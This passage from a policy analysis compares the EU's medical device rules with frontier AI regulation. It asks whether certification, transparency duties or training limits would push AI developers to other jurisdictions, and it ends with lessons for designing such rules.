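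Another difference is that a device maker needs a certificate before it can sell, while these state laws let a developer release a model without anyone's permission. The yearly audit in Illinois checks only whether the developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. Because developers don't need approval before release, delay is less likely than it was for devices, at least for now. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

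If certification became compulsory for AI models, a shortage of certifiers could cause longer delays than it did for devices. Europe had notified bodies with decades of experience when the MDR arrived, whereas independent evaluation of frontier models is a new field. According to CSIS, the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers lets a company skip outside evaluation if it can't find an adequate evaluator, or if its model is similar to one already considered safe. A shortage then doesn't delay the release, but nobody outside the company checks the model.

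The size of the regulated market matters as much for AI as for devices. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated that the EU accounts for at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and the EU's share must be smaller. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer can therefore delay a model's release in Europe, but it can hardly give up those three states. Smaller countries have less leverage. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an analysis of British policy, Britain's limited market could leave it open to "regulatory flight".

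AI work also moves more easily than device work. Sales of digital tokens are an extreme case of such mobility. According to *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026), after American regulators signalled in July 2017 that they might treat these sales as securities offerings, sellers could credibly move to Europe because buyers were online everywhere and moving cost little. A frontier AI developer is less mobile because it needs hundreds of specialists and enormous data centres. Its home government may also restrict what it can take abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the restrictions ended (Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*). But an engineer in San Francisco can train a model on computers in Texas or Norway. Mobility therefore makes work more likely to move abroad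 when a rule depends on where a model is trained, but matters little when the rule depends on where the model is sold.

Any waiting period is more costly for AI than it was for devices, because AI models go out of date sooner. A device may sell for a decade or more, so a year's delay removes a modest part of its sales, whereas a frontier model delayed by a year may be out of date before it is released.

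### Three kinds of AI rule

The table gives the most likely response to each kind of rule, depending on who adopts it. These are judgements based on the differences above, since nobody has tested the stricter rules.

| Rule | One American state | The EU | The whole United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency duty | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |
| Third-party certification before release | Compliance if it takes weeks, later launch if it takes months | Later launch than in the United States | Later launch at home, perhaps after a launch abroad |
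| Limit on training | Training moves to another state | Europe's few leading developers train elsewhere | Some training moves abroad, and developers try to get more from smaller training runs |

The cost of a transparency law like California's SB 53 falls on the developer, mostly as staff time. There seems to be no reliable estimate of that time, but estimates for another California rule, on privacy risk assessments, give a rough sense of scale. The official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while two chatbots prompted to act as compliance officers projected 400 to 580 (AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*).

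If a frontier developer needed 100 times the highest of these figures, or 58,000 hours, and paid $200 an hour, it would spend $11.6 million. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so it took in that much about every hour and a half. Revenue isn't profit, but no developer would give up California to save $11.6 million.

The penalties are small too. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), which is about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A developer that disliked the duty would therefore be more likely to do the minimum and risk a fine than to leave, which would cost far more.

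If AI models needed third-party certification before release, the developer would pay the certifier and lose sales while it waited. Its customers, including start-ups that build products on the model, would also bear much of the cost.

| Time to certify | What customers in the regulated market can use |
|---|---|
| 1 month | The newest model, for three months out of every four |
| 6 months | A model one or two versions old |
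| 13 months | A model three or four versions old |

Getting a device certificate in Europe usually takes thirteen months or more. If the EU alone imposed such a wait on AI, a start-up in Berlin would be working with a much older model than its competitor in Boston. Developers could not shorten the wait by moving their companies, but they would launch elsewhere first, as American device companies did when the FDA was the slower regulator. They might never certify their minor models, which could be obsolete before the certificate arrived.

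A certifier's fees would matter little to a company of Anthropic's size but could keep a new developer out of the market. Rogers's study of American devices suggests this danger is real, since newcomers gained most when the FDA relaxed its requirements. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models that uses the FDA as a reference, lists several steps governments should take before any approval requirement begins.

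If California banned the use of computers in the state for the largest AI training runs, developers would rent computers in Nevada, and their engineers could stay in San Francisco. If the law instead covered anyone in California who directed such a run, developers would have to move their engineers too, and would most likely do so.

A national limit would be harder to escape, because developers would need another country with enough chips and electricity, and export controls could stop them from taking their models there. The losses would also be much larger. The leading developers would lose their next generation of models, their customers would lose whatever those models could have done for them, and foreign competitors would gain.

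Developers might also make better models without exceeding the limit. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that nearly every major rule for frontier AI is based on the assumption that progress comes mainly from larger initial training runs, and argues that recent events have undermined this assumption. If that is right, a limit based on computing power could drive few developers away but also do little to slow AI progress.

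Lawmakers could turn the limit into a market-access rule by banning the sale of any model trained beyond it, wherever the training took place. A developer would then gain nothing in that market by moving. But regulators would have to find out how much computing power a foreign company had used, and developers could still sell the banned model in other countries.

The device record is a poor guide to limits on AI training. The closest parallel in the MDR is the requirements for clinical investigations in the EU, and applications to run these have stayed steady. But those requirements govern how a company may run a trial, whereas a training limit would forbid the work.

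### When companies follow one market's rules everywhere

Strict rules can also spread abroad instead of driving companies out. Companies sometimes apply EU rules to products they sell in other countries, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung analysed whether the AI Act would have this effect, based on a draft of the law.

In their account, a company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one version of its product everywhere or a separate version in Europe. In simplified form, it sells one version if:

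extra cost of complying abroad + profit lost on sales abroad < cost of maintaining a second version

Suppose a company makes software for screening job applicants. Each year, using the EU version worldwide would cost it $2 million in extra checks and $1 million in lost profit, while keeping a separate version for other markets would cost $5 million in engineering. The company would save $2 million a year by following EU rules everywhere. If the EU only required a notice on the screen, a separate version would cost almost nothing, and the company could show the notice only to Europeans.

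Siegmann and Anderljung identify five conditions that make a single version more likely.

| Condition | Why it matters | Their assessment for AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A large market served by a few multinational companies | Leaving is expensive, and the same companies sell elsewhere | Mostly met, but many high-risk uses are local |
| Stricter rules than in other places | Otherwise there is nothing to spread | Likely, compared with the United States |
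| Capable regulators | Well-written rules cost less to follow, and enforcement makes companies follow them | Generally strong, but less certain for AI |
| Demand that falls little when the product costs more or does less | The market stays worth serving | Likely at first, but supply could shrink over time |
| Separate versions that are expensive to maintain | One version is cheaper | True for some products, especially if a rule affects early development |

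They thought the effect was particularly likely for medical devices that use AI, likely for some general-purpose models, and less likely for credit scoring, which differs from country to country. They also expected that some developers might launch in other markets first. Both could happen if a company released a model in the United States and later replaced it everywhere with the version it had adapted for Europe.

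Evidence since then is mixed. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies and found that 47 per cent of those citing the AI Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). But a foreign company that sells in Europe has to deal with the Act anyway, so citing it doesn't show that the company gives customers elsewhere the same protection. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have changed only their European services in response to EU digital rules. Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks.

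Rules for frontier developers have nevertheless become more alike. CSIS found that all nine sets of rules it compared include a published safety framework, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. It doesn't credit the Brussels effect, because many of the same experts and companies helped shape the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. A developer can use much of the same testing and paperwork in the EU and California. OpenAI asked California to align its rules with the EU's code, according to TechTarget. As the rules become more alike, a developer saves less by moving from one place to the other.

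### Does the device case understate the danger?

People who expect more flight from AI rules than from device rules can point out that several governments see AI as a source of economic and military power, whereas none was racing to build stents. Those governments would welcome developers that felt unwanted elsewhere. If a lead of a few months matters in AI, a delay that would be tolerable for a catheter could be serious. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but argues against this view.

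A country could also lose its lead without any company moving. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Companies list possible harms in a prospectus, so this isn't a forecast, but a count of relocations would miss such a loss.

Customers can also escape AI rules more easily than device rules. A European company can download a Chinese model published for anyone to run, while a hospital has no similar way to get an uncertified catheter. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that such models are catching up with the most capable ones but have weaker safeguards, and that Western regulators will find them harder to control.

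These are good reasons to avoid long waits and purely local limits on training. They are much weaker objections to publishing a safety framework, which takes little time from research. Some safety rules may also protect a country's lead. Anthropic says outsiders have tried to copy its models and that the files containing them are valuable targets for foreign spies. Nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared require developers to guard against theft.

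The opposite argument is that AI safety rules are less likely to drive innovation away than the device case suggests. The MDR imposed heavy costs on thousands of manufacturers, many of them small, whereas the main frontier AI duties are cheap to meet and cover a handful of companies with billions in revenue. If the MDR caused no measurable exodus, one would expect these laws to be even less likely to cause one.

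That conclusion is reasonable for the laws now in force, but future laws could cost far more. There are also so few developers that the departure of one would be a large loss. And a company may decide never to start a project. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which reviews why organisations abandon AI systems, discusses this possibility and cites unclear rules and the cost of complying as reasons. Projects that never begin are as hard to count in AI as in medical devices.

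### Lessons for the design of AI rules

The clearest lesson is to build certifying capacity before setting the deadline. The EU set the MDR's deadline first and had to keep extending the transition. An AI law could start the requirement a set time after several qualified evaluators can take on work. Illinois partly addresses the problem by delaying its audits until January 2028, 18 months after the governor signed the law, but that date applies whether or not enough auditors are ready.

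Guidance and technical standards also need to be ready before the rules apply, or lawmakers may have to postpone the rules, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk requirements (AI Central). Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet GovAI found fewer delayed models in Britain. GovAI thinks this is likely because the EU enforced its law more strictly and was slower to clarify how it applies to language models. Clearer guidance might therefore shorten delays without weakening the law.

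Under the MDR, new devices had to queue for certificates behind existing ones. If existing AI models need certificates too, new models should not have to wait behind them. Certifiers could also start testing while a developer is still working on a model, which would ease the trade-off between evidence and delay that Grennan and Town studied for stents.

Compliance costs should rise with the size of the developer or the risk of the model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would set requirements by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). This approach would spare small companies the burden that fell on small device makers, but a small company might still build a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act addresses this problem by letting the AI Office apply the strictest duties to models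 below the Act's computing threshold.

Finally, governments should start collecting data before a rule applies, so that researchers have the baseline they lacked for devices. GovAI has shown that researchers can compare AI release dates across markets. Regulators could also record where developers train their models and employ their researchers, to tell whether a developer has delayed a launch or moved its work elsewhere.
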